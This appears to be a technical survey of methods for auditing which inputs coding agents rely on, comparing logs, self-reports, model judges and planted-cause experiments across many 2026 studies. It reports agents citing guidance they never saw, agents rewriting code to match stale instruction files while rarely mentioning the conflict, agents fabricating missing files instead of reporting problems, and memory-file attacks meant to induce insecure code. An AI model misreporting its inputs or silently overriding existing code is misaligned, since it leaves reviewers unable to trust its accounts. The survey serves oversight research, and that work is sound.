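Execution records can confirm only part of many claims. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system that reads large collections of agent runs and reports patterns in them. The researchers recalculated every figure they could check against the execution records, and all matched. One report claimed that 84% of the failed runs that used Python contained a silent computation error. The records confirmed how many failed runs used Python, but they can't confirm whether a run contained such an error, because that is a judgement about its content. Similarly,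 if an auditor claims that "the agent opened config.py and used its time zone", the records can confirm that the agent opened the file, but not that it used the time zone.

Agents sometimes name inputs they never received. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents trained on example runs that another copy of the model had written with a guide in its prompt. The researchers removed the guide before training, but the examples still contained phrases such as "According to the task guidance". After training, in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs, depending on the model and task, the agents referred to guidance that wasn't in their context. The tasks were simulated housework, online shopping and visual puzzles, not work in repositories.

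These agents also show why the result of a failed log check needs careful wording. They had no guide to read, so a claim that they read one is false. But training had taught them to behave as the guide recommended, so the guide may well have influenced their actions through the model's parameters. The log rules out influence through the prompt but not through training.

The researchers used a model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, to find these references, and checked it for both false positives and misses. People agreed with 255 of 260 references it had flagged. A different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, re-examined 1,245 runs in which Kimi had found nothing. People reviewed the two models' disagreements and confirmed five misses. This is a good design, but it can't detect a reference that both models overlooked, and it works only because the text shows whether a guide was in the prompt.

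### Agreement with the agent's own account

If an auditor and an agent name the same inputs, both may be right, or the auditor may have copied the agent. The calendar assistant's summary lists the issue, parser.py and the failing test as the inputs it relied on. An auditor that read this summary and gave the same list would add no new evidence. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because either could be wrong.

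*MemoSync* (2026), a tool for managing what a coding agent remembers, labels verdicts based on the agent's citations "self-reported" and verdicts from a separate review "audit-found". The review runs in a separate branch of the conversation after the agent finishes, and compares the whole exchange with each stored memory that the agent received. It classifies each memory as violated, as having changed what the agent did, as not applicable, or as having no visible effect. In the paper's example, the review finds that the agent broke a stored rule about payments, because the transcript contains an amount of 12.5 and the rule apparently required whole cents.

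Anyone can confirm a violation like that by reading the line. The verdict that a memory changed what the agent did is harder to confirm, because it is a claim about influence based only on the transcript. The "audit-found" label doesn't guarantee that a finding is independent of the agent's explanation, since the review covers the full exchange and may draw on that explanation without citing it.

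### Removing the agents' conclusion

An experiment can show how much an auditor depends on what agents tell it. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a six-step supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods in a shop. An agent handled each step and filed a report. Arslan planted a fault, either a contradictory quantity or a missing record, at one of the first five steps. An auditor model then had to name the step where the fault began.

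Each report from an agent that had noticed a problem gave the type of problem, the step where the agent suspected it began, and a description in free text. Arslan ran the auditor on the same reports with and without the suspected step. The original documents, the rest of each report and the auditor's instructions stayed the same. In the table, the agents' suggestion counts as right if at least one of them named the true origin:

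| Agents | Their suggestion | Auditor's accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

In 94.4% of the cases where the GPT agents were wrong, the auditor still named a step that one of them had suggested. Without the suggestions, the rate fell to 3.4%. The auditor's accuracy of 4.1% was far below the 20% expected from guessing among five steps. The auditor could do the task, since it found the origin in 60.3% of the same cases when it read the original documentation instead of the reports.

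The suggestions helped when they were right, so removing them is a trade-off:

net change = P(wrong) × change when wrong + P(right) × change when right

With the GPT figures, removing the suggestions raises the auditor's overall accuracy if the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time, because 0.26 × 41.2 roughly equals 0.74 × 14.7. The threshold for the Claude agents is about 25%, and they were wrong in about 27% of the cases compared, which explains why the auditor's overall accuracy hardly changed for them (63.2% with the suggestions and 63.5% without). For the GPT agents, it rose from 26.0% to 35.5%. This rise is smaller than the two GPT rows imply, so the overall figure presumably includes cases outside these two groups.

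Stronger auditors had the same weakness. When the GPT agents were wrong, removing their suggestions raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. Arslan repeated the experiment with a simulated software delivery process, in which agents from separate vendors build, test and scan the code. There, removing the suggestions raised accuracy even more when the agents were wrong, by 47.7 and 61.1 points, and did not clearly lower it when they were right. Arslan suggests that these records contained enough other evidence for the auditor to find the fault without the agents' suggestions.

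The auditor also rarely raised a problem that no agent had mentioned. It reported no problems in 7,996 cases with no fault and no alarm from any agent, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that used only such cases. But when an agent raised a false alarm in a faultless case, the auditor blamed an innocent party 34.4% of the time with the GPT agents and 62.6% of the time with the Claude agents.

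The main comparison was exploratory. Arslan's planned hypothesis was about how shared responsibility affects the reporting of problems, and the experiment didn't support it. Both environments were also synthetic, and the auditor had to find the origin of a fault, not the inputs behind an action. But the deletion changed only one field, and the result held when Arslan ran both versions again in a random order. This result is strong evidence that an auditor can repeat a stated conclusion even when better evidence is available.

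Investigators can run the same check on a coding agent's transcript by deleting the calendar assistant's closing summary, which credits the failing test, and asking the auditor again. If the auditor no longer names the failing test, it probably took its original answer from the summary. That answer could still be right, because the summary may have been true, as the losses in the table show. But the self-report and the auditor's answer would count as one piece of evidence about the failing test.

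### Agreement beyond chance

An independent judge avoids some of this problem, provided the judge doesn't see the auditor's answer. The usual way to report how well two sets of labels match is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose an auditor and a judge each label 100 inputs as used or unused, with these invented results:

| | Judge: used | Judge: unused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
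| Auditor: used | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Auditor: unused | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 inputs, so the observed agreement is 0.80. But two people who each labelled 30 inputs as used at random would also agree on many of them. The expected agreement is

0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.58

Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two actually achieved:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

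A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance.

The correction matters a lot when measuring reliance, because agents use only a few of the inputs they receive. Suppose the auditor and the judge both label 2 inputs as used and 88 as unused, and disagree on the other 10, with each labelling five of them as used. They now agree on 90 inputs instead of 80, but kappa falls to 0.23. Each labels seven inputs as used, but only two of those are the same. Reporting only "90% agreement" would hide that they mostly disagree about which inputs the agent used.

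Kappa also does not show the direction of the disagreements. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) used a model to extract instructions from the context files that coding agents read, such as AGENTS.md, and people then checked the model's labels. On two of the labels, over 90% of the corrections changed a "yes" to a "no". An auditor with the same bias would name too many inputs, and an investigator who knew this could be more confident that an unnamed input was not used than that a named one was.

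A high kappa doesn't mean the labels are true. If the auditor and the judge both copied the agent's summary, their kappa would be 1.

### How well auditors and judges agree

*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests whether memory systems help coding agents and examines why they often don't. It collects 231 cases in which an agent solved a task in fewer of its four runs with a memory system than without one. A script labelled the first thing that went wrong in each case. In 37 cases the system had never stored the useful history, and in 3 it retrieved something unrelated. In 160 it retrieved relevant history in a poor form, for example with the fix buried in a long transcript. In the other 31 the agent received a good record and still did worse.

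Two judge models from other model families then relabelled all 231 cases, using the same written rules and without seeing the script's labels. One judge matched the script in 56.3% of cases (kappa 0.32) and the other in 44.2% (kappa 0.24). The judges matched each other in 53.2% of cases (kappa 0.35). Agreement was low in all three comparisons, which suggests the fault wasn't only in the script.

Most of the disagreement was over what counted as a shared file, directory or identifier, the rule for deciding whether a retrieved record was unrelated or merely in poor form. When a judge and the script agreed on that, they gave the same overall label in 78.3% of cases. All three also agreed exactly on which histories the system had never stored, although this is less impressive because the researchers had given the judges that information. The retrieved record was usually at fault under every set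 of labels, with shares between 61.9% and 81.4%. The researchers therefore rely on this broad result and warn that the finer breakdown depends on how their script applies the rule.

Agreement can be even weaker despite similar totals. *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for points in coding runs where an agent could reasonably have gone either way. It used 43 issues that an agent had solved in some attempts and failed in others. For each issue, an auditor compared one success with one failure and located the earliest difference in decisions that seemed to matter. The auditor then judged, without knowing which attempt had succeeded, whether both next actions were reasonable.

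GLM-5.1 found 31 such decision points, and a second auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 26 when it repeated the work from the start. These totals look close, but the individual cases match much less well:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol: yes | GPT-5.6 Sol: no |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1: yes | 20 | 11 |
| GLM-5.1: no | 6 | 6 |

The two auditors picked 31 and 26 of the 43 cases, with 20 in common. Random selections of the same sizes would have about 19 in common. The auditors agreed in 60.5% of cases, compared with 54.6% expected by chance, so kappa is only 0.129. Li, Yu and colleagues state that the totals don't establish agreement on individual cases.

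The auditors agreed in 40 of the 43 cases on whether the attempts contained a meaningful difference. They agreed less when judging the actions. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol used the decision points that GLM-5.1 had located, in 28 of the cases, kappa rose only to 0.205. GLM-5.1 wasn't very consistent with itself either. When it judged each pair of actions a second time with their order reversed, its judgement changed in 16 of 40 cases. An auditor should pass this simple test before anyone compares it with a judge, because one that contradicts itself can't agree reliably with anybody else. GLM-5.1 had also produced the coding runs it was assessing.

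Neither study examined which inputs an agent relied on, so these figures don't predict how well auditors would agree on that question. They do show that capable models can disagree widely about a coding run when the question requires interpretation.

Agreement can be much higher. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) studied whether coding agents add logging statements to the programs they write. A jury of three models classified developers' instructions about logging, and its labels agreed with manual ones at a kappa of 0.83. But the researchers had repeatedly revised their prompts until the agreement was high enough. An auditor tuned this way needs a further test on labels not used in the tuning, because the revised prompts may partly fit the quirks of the original sample.

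### What a panel of models cannot show

Adding judges makes a reference label more stable and is a good way to catch simple errors. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) wrote a program that sorts coding agents' tool calls into categories such as searching, reading, editing and testing, and applied it to 143,209 runs. To check the program without human labels, they had six models from different developers label 500 tool calls without seeing the program's answers. A label became the reference only if at least five of the six models agreed on it.

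The models reached that level of agreement on the main operation in 94.0% of cases, and the program matched their label in 82.4% of those. For the type of file change (creating, editing or deleting), the models agreed in 98.2% of cases, but the program matched them in only 68.8% of those. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore treat the measures that depend on the file-change label with more caution. The comparison excludes cases without a reference label, which are probably the harder ones.

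The researchers state that the panel's consensus "cannot infer latent agent intent", judge whether a patch is correct or show how many actions the program missed. The consensus covers single actions and doesn't validate measures of longer sequences. They also concede that the models may share systematic biases, which could also affect a panel asked about reliance. If all six models tend to credit a settings file whenever one of its values appears in an edit, they would unanimously name config.py for the calendar edit, whether or not the assistant had used it. Their consensus would show only that config.py is the obvious answer to someone reading the transcript.

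Judges from the same model family are even less independent. *SWE-Touch* (2026), which tests how coding agents respond when a user edits the code during a run, used two separate calls to GPT-5.5 to label each failure. It hid the agent's identity and score from the judges, required every label to cite specific events, and ranked evidence from the code above the agent's stated intent. These precautions are sensible, but two calls to one model can repeat the same mistake, so their agreement mostly measures how consistent GPT-5.5 is.

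Judges recruited to test an auditor should also see the complete transcript and be asked exactly what the auditor was asked. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compared checks on logged tool calls with the scores of judges that matched an agent's answer against a reference description of the task. The judges ranked the models differently from the log checks, and a large causal effect looked five to nine times smaller in their scores. The paper concludes that the judges were answering a different question, which was whether the answer fitted the description.

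### Combining the three checks

No published study appears to have scored one transcript-reading auditor of coding agents against logs, self-reports and independent judges together. *MemoSync* comes closest by recording which verdicts came from the agent and which from the review, but that record doesn't show whether a verdict is right.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) offers a model for such a study, though it concerns a different kind of agent. It examines what an AI companion tells users about itself, for example about its memory. It compares each claim with users' judgements, logs of what the system wrote to storage, and the system's source code, then marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. The "unresolved" category keeps missing evidence from counting for or against a claim.

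Checking against logs, self-reports and judges would probably leave most of an auditor's claims about reliance unsettled. Suppose the auditor claims that the calendar edit relied on AGENTS.md. The log shows that the model received the file, the assistant's summary doesn't mention it, and a judge might agree with the auditor because the edit uses the prescribed module. None of this shows that the assistant would have written something else without the file. Even a claim that passes all three checks can be false. For example, the claim that the assistant relied on the failing test would be false if it had memorised the published fix. The three checks are useful for rejecting bad auditors, but an auditor that passes them still needs to be tested on cases with known answers.

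### Planting a cause

Researchers can create test cases with known answers by planting an input and confirming, with repeated runs, that it changes what the agent does. They use planted hints to test self-reports, and synthetic systems with known causes to test replay calculations. The same approach can test both the inputs an auditor names and those it leaves out, whereas a log cannot test both.

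For the calendar assistant, researchers might add a rule to AGENTS.md that every new function name must end in "_kite". The assistant would almost never write such a name unprompted, so if it does, the rule caused it. But an auditor could find that rule with a simple text search. A harder test would add something that changes the agent's behaviour without its wording appearing in the edit, such as a note that the maintainers review changes on their phones. Suppose the assistant writes a short edit in 90 of 100 runs with the note and 40 of 100 without it. If the note never makes an edit longer, about 50 of the 90 short edits happened because of it, and the other 40 would have been short anyway. An auditor that attributed all 90 to the note would overstate its effect, so auditors should be scored on how closely their answers match the measured rate of about 50 in 90.

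Arslan's design includes two other precautions worth copying. The fault occurred equally often at each of the five steps, so an auditor that always blamed the same step would score only 20%. Every faulty case had a matching version without the fault, which made it possible to count false alarms. A test of reliance could add decoys, which are inputs that look important but made no difference in repeated runs. An auditor that named the decoys as often as the real causes would be judging inputs by how important they look.

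The answer key needs checking as well. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports that the answer stored as correct contradicted the request in 38% of the tasks that the researchers could verify. An input that researchers meant to influence the agent may also have had no effect on a particular run, as with the attacks that a stronger agent blocked in the NeuroTaint tests.

An intervention can overturn an explanation that looks convincing in a transcript. The script in *VibeMemBench* marked 64 of the poor-quality memory records as polluted by instructions left over from other tasks, which suggests that these instructions misled the agents. Deleting the marked lines from 62 of these records and rerunning the agents recovered an average of 0.60 solved runs per case, while deleting the same number of other lines at random recovered 0.48. The length of the records therefore seems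 to have caused most of the harm. Agreement about which lines were instructions would not have revealed this.

An auditor that scores well on planted causes won't necessarily score well on other code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested auditors of scientific work against answers that no model had supplied, including faults planted in data. It concludes that the share of faults an auditor finds depends on the material, the auditor, the auditor's rulebook and how serious a finding must be to count. Planted causes are also probably easier to spot than ordinary ones, so an auditor that finds 80% of them in a test will probably find a smaller share of the real causes in everyday runs.

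## Experiments on coding assistants in repositories

Several research groups have run controlled experiments on the inputs that coding assistants receive in a repository. They add or remove an instruction file, make it contradict the code, or cut down the source code the model sees, and then compare what the assistant does. The results show which kinds of input tend to change an assistant's work and how well its own account reflects those effects. Because the results are averages over many tasks, they can't show which input led to a particular edit.

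### Following a file without gaining from it

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents with and without instruction files. They used 300 SWE-bench tasks from repositories without such files and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted each task once with no file and once with a model-generated file. It also attempted the new tasks once with the developers' own file.

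The files clearly changed what the agents did. Agents used uv, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For repository-specific tools, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. These comparisons alone could mislead, because a file that mentions uv probably belongs to a project set up for it. But Gloaguen and colleagues also compared runs with and without a file, and agents used more of these tools when they had one.

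The files made little difference to how many tasks the agents solved. Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the SWE-bench tasks and 2% on the new ones, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files also raised the cost per task by 20% and 23% on the two sets, as agents ran more tests and searched and read more files.

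An agent can therefore rely on an input that doesn't help it. The file strongly affects whether the agent runs uv but has little effect on whether it passes the tests. The instructions may still be worthwhile, since a team can have good reasons to want uv that no test covers.

Many instruction files describe the repository's layout so that agents can find code faster, but agents needed about as many steps to reach a relevant file with the description as without it. GPT-5.1 mini needed more steps with the description. It searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its prompt. In a tool-call log, those extra reads could be mistaken for evidence that the file was especially important.

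Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found a similar pattern on 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with AGENTS.md in the prompt, while Codex passed 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. Khatri calculated that an experiment this small would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time.

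In one of these repositories, AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per task without the warning, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times when the same text was in a separate file that it had to open. Khatri noticed this only after the experiment and could compare just four tasks, so the result is only a hint that Claude Code relied on the warning, and it needs a proper test.

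*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* examined 4,550 pull requests (proposed code changes) by coding agents and found that they failed to comply with constructive requests about logging 67% of the time. The study looked at finished work and didn't remove any instructions, so it measured compliance rather than reliance. An agent that complied might have added the logging without being asked, and one that didn't comply might still have changed something because of the request.

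### When the file contradicts the code

Instruction files go out of date, and when one contradicts the code, it is easier to see which of the two an agent follows. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. In some, the file asked for progress messages with print while the code used Python's logging module. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. For each of the 16 kinds of convention, the file and the code swapped sides in some projects, so an agent that generally preferred logging would have matched the file in some projects and the code in others.

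The agents matched the file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the code in 4.2%. The remaining choices matched neither. Because the conventions appeared in both directions about equally often, subtracting one rate from the other gives a rough estimate of reliance:

0.901 − 0.042 ≈ 0.86

On average, an agent was 86 percentage points more likely to use a convention when the file asked for it and the code used the alternative than when the file asked for the alternative and the code used the convention. This comparison changes both the file and the code, but existing code should, if anything, encourage an agent to copy it, so the effect of the file alone is unlikely to be smaller.

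This reliance led Codex to rewrite existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues had already found in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) that agents followed a written standard over contradicting code in all 39 trials, even when this meant writing worse code.

Xu and Wu also ran every project with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, which told the agent to follow the existing code in such conflicts and to report them. The agents then matched the code in 91.4% of choices. Xu and Wu attribute the original preference to the software presenting the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models learn to give less authority. Their results fit this explanation but don't separate it from others, because the extra sentence tells the agent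 what to do. A more direct test would deliver the same convention as an instruction in some runs and as tool output in others.

Without the extra sentence, Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final message in 79 of 80 runs, while Codex did so in only 2 of 80. Both agents usually followed the file, Claude Code in 86.4% of its choices and Codex in 93.9%. Mentioning a conflict isn't quite the same as crediting the file for an edit, but a reviewer who concluded from Codex's silence that the file had no influence would usually have been wrong.

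### Harmful memory files

Anyone who can change an instruction file might use it to make an agent write vulnerable code. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested this risk in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, using 36 tasks in C and C++. "Memory file" is their term for files such as CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's counterpart to AGENTS.md. They wrote files that discouraged secure coding, in a milder and a more forceful version. Two agents, Claude Code and OpenCode (the latter run with two different models), did each task once without a file and once with each version. Tests then checked whether the new code was secure.

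The effects were small and inconsistent. Depending on the agent and the version of the file, the share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, rising in four of six cases. The researchers could compare 204 pairs of results for the same task, one with a file and one without. In 30 pairs, only one of the two results was secure, and in 15 of those it was the one without the file. If the files reliably led to vulnerable code, the result without the file would have been the secure one more often.

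The agents' statements about the file didn't correspond to how secure their code was. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages, while OpenCode named it almost only in its reasoning, which a reviewer may never read. In 18 sessions the agent called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it named the file in the final message in only four of them. In three of the 18, the code was insecure with the file and secure without it, and in two it was secure only with the file. In one of the three, the agent had explicitly decided to disregard the file.

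One Claude Code message gave the file as the reason for a choice that left the code vulnerable, and the run without the file had produced secure code. This suggests that the agent relied on the file, but each condition had only one run, so the agent might have made the same choice in another run without the file. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the harmful guidance from that of having any extra file, because it had no harmless file for comparison. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to add one.

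### How much code is enough

Researchers have also removed parts of the source code to find out how much a model needs. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, used 70 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose official fix changes at least two files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the right files in one of three forms and had to write the fix without opening anything else or running any tests:

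| Form of the files | Tasks solved | Average tokens of code |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 of 70 | 25,426 |
| Code to be edited, with outlines of the rest | 23 of 70 | 8,629 |
| Code to be edited, with most of the rest deleted | 25 of 70 | 6,876 |

All the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The two shorter forms also had an advantage over whole files, because they showed the model where to make the edit. Comparing the shorter forms with each other is fairer, and it gives no sign that the outlines helped. An agent that can run tests and open more files might benefit from the outlines in ways this experiment couldn't detect.

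Replacing the source code with a description did much more harm. Sam-Bodden asked the model 45 questions about how particular classes behave. It answered 27 correctly from the source code but only 4 from written summaries, whether a frontier model or a small one had written them. When software compacts a conversation, a summary of parser.py may likewise omit a detail that an edit depends on.

Mohammadi and colleagues invented four programming libraries, which models were therefore unlikely to have memorised, and asked models to update code from the first version of each library to the second. When the prompt left out the update rules and source files, the models met none of the 12 requirements in any of 154 trials. When the prompt included them, the models met at least nine requirements in 299 of 300 trials. The models evidently relied on the supplied text.

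With a real library, the models could fill in some of the missing text from memory. Renaming everything in that library made what they had memorised far less useful, and 66 of 70 trials across seven models passed the same 24 of 79 tests. On SWE-bench, where the models probably already knew the repositories, the files an agent read no longer predicted whether it would succeed.

Agents that lacked a fact often guessed it or made up the missing file instead of reporting a problem. An investigator who removes an input should therefore check what the new edit contains, not just whether the agent produced one.

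A decision often requires several pieces of code together. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Complement*, took 500 points from recorded agent runs and had experts review lists of what the agent still needed for its next decision. Each list contains one or more requirements and the pieces of code that could meet each one. A set of code is sufficient only if it meets them all:

sufficient = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

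Here cⱼ is 1 if the set meets requirement j and 0 if it doesn't, so a single unmet requirement makes the product 0. A sufficient set is minimal if the agent needs everything in it.

To see whether completeness matters, Feng and colleagues gave two models the evidence for 52 repair decisions and asked them which code to change. They then replaced everything that met one of the requirements with other code. The precision of the models' choices fell from 64.9% to 52.6% for DeepSeek-v4-flash and from 66.7% to 55.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test on 23 complete repairs, the agent got the failing tests to pass in 11 tasks before the same kind of removal and in 8 after it, a difference that could be chance.

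Even when an input is sufficient for a decision, the agent may have relied on a different one. Feng and colleagues list more than one minimal sufficient set for 124 of the 500 decisions. In the calendar example, the assistant needs parser.py to locate the fault and either config.py or the test output to get "Europe/Berlin", so there are two minimal sets. If the assistant read all three, we can't tell from these sets where it got the time zone. It may also have relied on something outside both sets, such as the issue or a memorised fix. Like the gold context in *ContextBench*, a sufficient set describes what the task requires and can't establish which inputs the agent relied on.

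An agent can also rely on an input that is neither sufficient nor correct. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the existing code showed the right convention, but the agents usually followed an outdated file.

### How much identical runs differ

All these experiments compare runs that would have differed somewhat anyway. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) shows how easily this can produce a false result. Renor tested whether a reminder helps a small coding agent, using Gemma 4 31B, after the software compacts its conversation. The software reminded the agent by putting its latest finding about the repository back into the prompt.

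| Tasks | Solved with reminder | Solved without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 | 29 | 25 | +8.3 points |
| Next 50 | 18 | 23 | −10.0 points |
| All 98 | 47 | 48 | −1.0 point |

The reminder's apparent benefit on Renor's first 48 tasks may have been due to variation between runs. Renor ran those tasks twice without the reminder, and 9 of them changed outcome. On five of the 48, the agent succeeded with the reminder and failed in its first run without it, but it solved all five in its second run without it.

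The share of outcomes that change between identical runs determines how large an experiment has to be. If that share is d and the experiment compares n pairs of runs, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is roughly

√(d / n) = √(0.1875 / 48) ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 percentage points for Renor's first 48 tasks. To detect a difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That is about 18 points with 48 tasks and 12 points with all 98. An experiment that could detect a difference of 5 points would need about 590 tasks.

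Sam-Bodden sent identical prompts to the same model again, at the setting meant to remove randomness, and 6 of the 70 tasks (about 9%) still changed outcome. In the memory-file experiment, 15% of the pairs differed, which is between this figure and Renor's 19%. The comparison is rough because the agents and tasks were different, but chance could easily produce that many differences.

Renor's null result also doesn't show that the agent ignored the reminders. In the first 48 tasks, the software had something to insert at only 47% of compactions on one computing service and 65% on another, so the agent often received no reminder. When a reminder arrived, it might have changed the agent's next step without changing whether the agent solved the task.

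Experiments can detect reliance with far fewer runs if they measure an action that would be rare without the input. Agents almost never used uv unless a file mentioned it, so even a few uses are evidence that they relied on the file. Task success is a much noisier measure because it depends on many other things.

### Auditing the time-zone patch

A reviewer can combine these methods and leave the most demanding one until last. The following audit of the calendar patch illustrates this with invented results and is not an established protocol. The reviewer wants to know whether the assistant took "Europe/Berlin" from the project or from the user who reported the fault.

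Reading the log takes the least compute because it requires no model calls. A complete log shows that the issue, AGENTS.md, config.py, parser.py and the output of the failing test all reached the model before the edit. The reviewer can conclude that any of these five inputs could have influenced the edit, but can't tell from the log which of them did.

The reviewer next reads the assistant's closing summary. It mentions the issue, parser.py and the failing test, and nothing in the log contradicts it. Because the assistant credits a complaint from Berlin, the reviewer has reason to check the issue, but can't conclude that the time zone came from it. The summary doesn't mention config.py, but this is weak evidence that the assistant didn't rely on that file, because Codex rarely mentioned the conflicts in Xu and Wu's experiment.

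Using an auditor model takes at least one model call. The reviewer first deletes the closing summary so that the auditor can't copy it. The auditor lists AGENTS.md, parser.py and the failing test, whose output also contains the zone. The reviewer may now conclude that the zone has a plausible source other than the issue, and that its origin is in dispute. The two accounts agree on parser.py but not on AGENTS.md. The reviewer doesn't need to run a replay for AGENTS.md, because using zoneinfo is acceptable whatever the reason.

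A reviewer who only wants a sound patch can stop here and ask the assistant to read the zone from config.py instead of copying it, which would fix the patch wherever the copied zone came from. Replays are worth running if the team wants to know whether the assistant tends to copy details from bug reports into code, since that could affect later patches.

The reviewer then changes only the disputed inputs. In one condition, the issue comes from a user in Madrid, where clocks are also two hours ahead of UTC in summer, so the complaint still makes sense. In another, the issue stays the same but config.py and the test use Madrid. The assistant starts each run from the original request, so that everything it writes fits the changed text. With 20 runs per condition, the results might be:

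| Place in the issue | Zone in config.py and the test | Edits with Berlin | Edits with Madrid | Other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Berlin | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Madrid | Berlin | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Berlin | Madrid | 2 | 15 | 3 |

Changing the issue lowers the rate of Berlin edits from 0.85 to 0.80, a difference that could easily be chance. Changing the project lowers it to 0.10. The reviewer may conclude that the assistant usually follows the project when the two disagree, and that it probably did so in the original run, where they agreed. The assistant is also unlikely to have been repeating a memorised fix, because it would then probably have kept writing Berlin in the third condition.

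These runs don't distinguish reliance on config.py from reliance on the test. That would take another condition in which the two contain different time zones, but the reviewer has little reason to run it, since in the repository both contain the project's own zone. If most edits had instead switched to Madrid when only the issue changed, the reviewer should reject the patch and check the assistant's other recent patches for details copied from bug reports.
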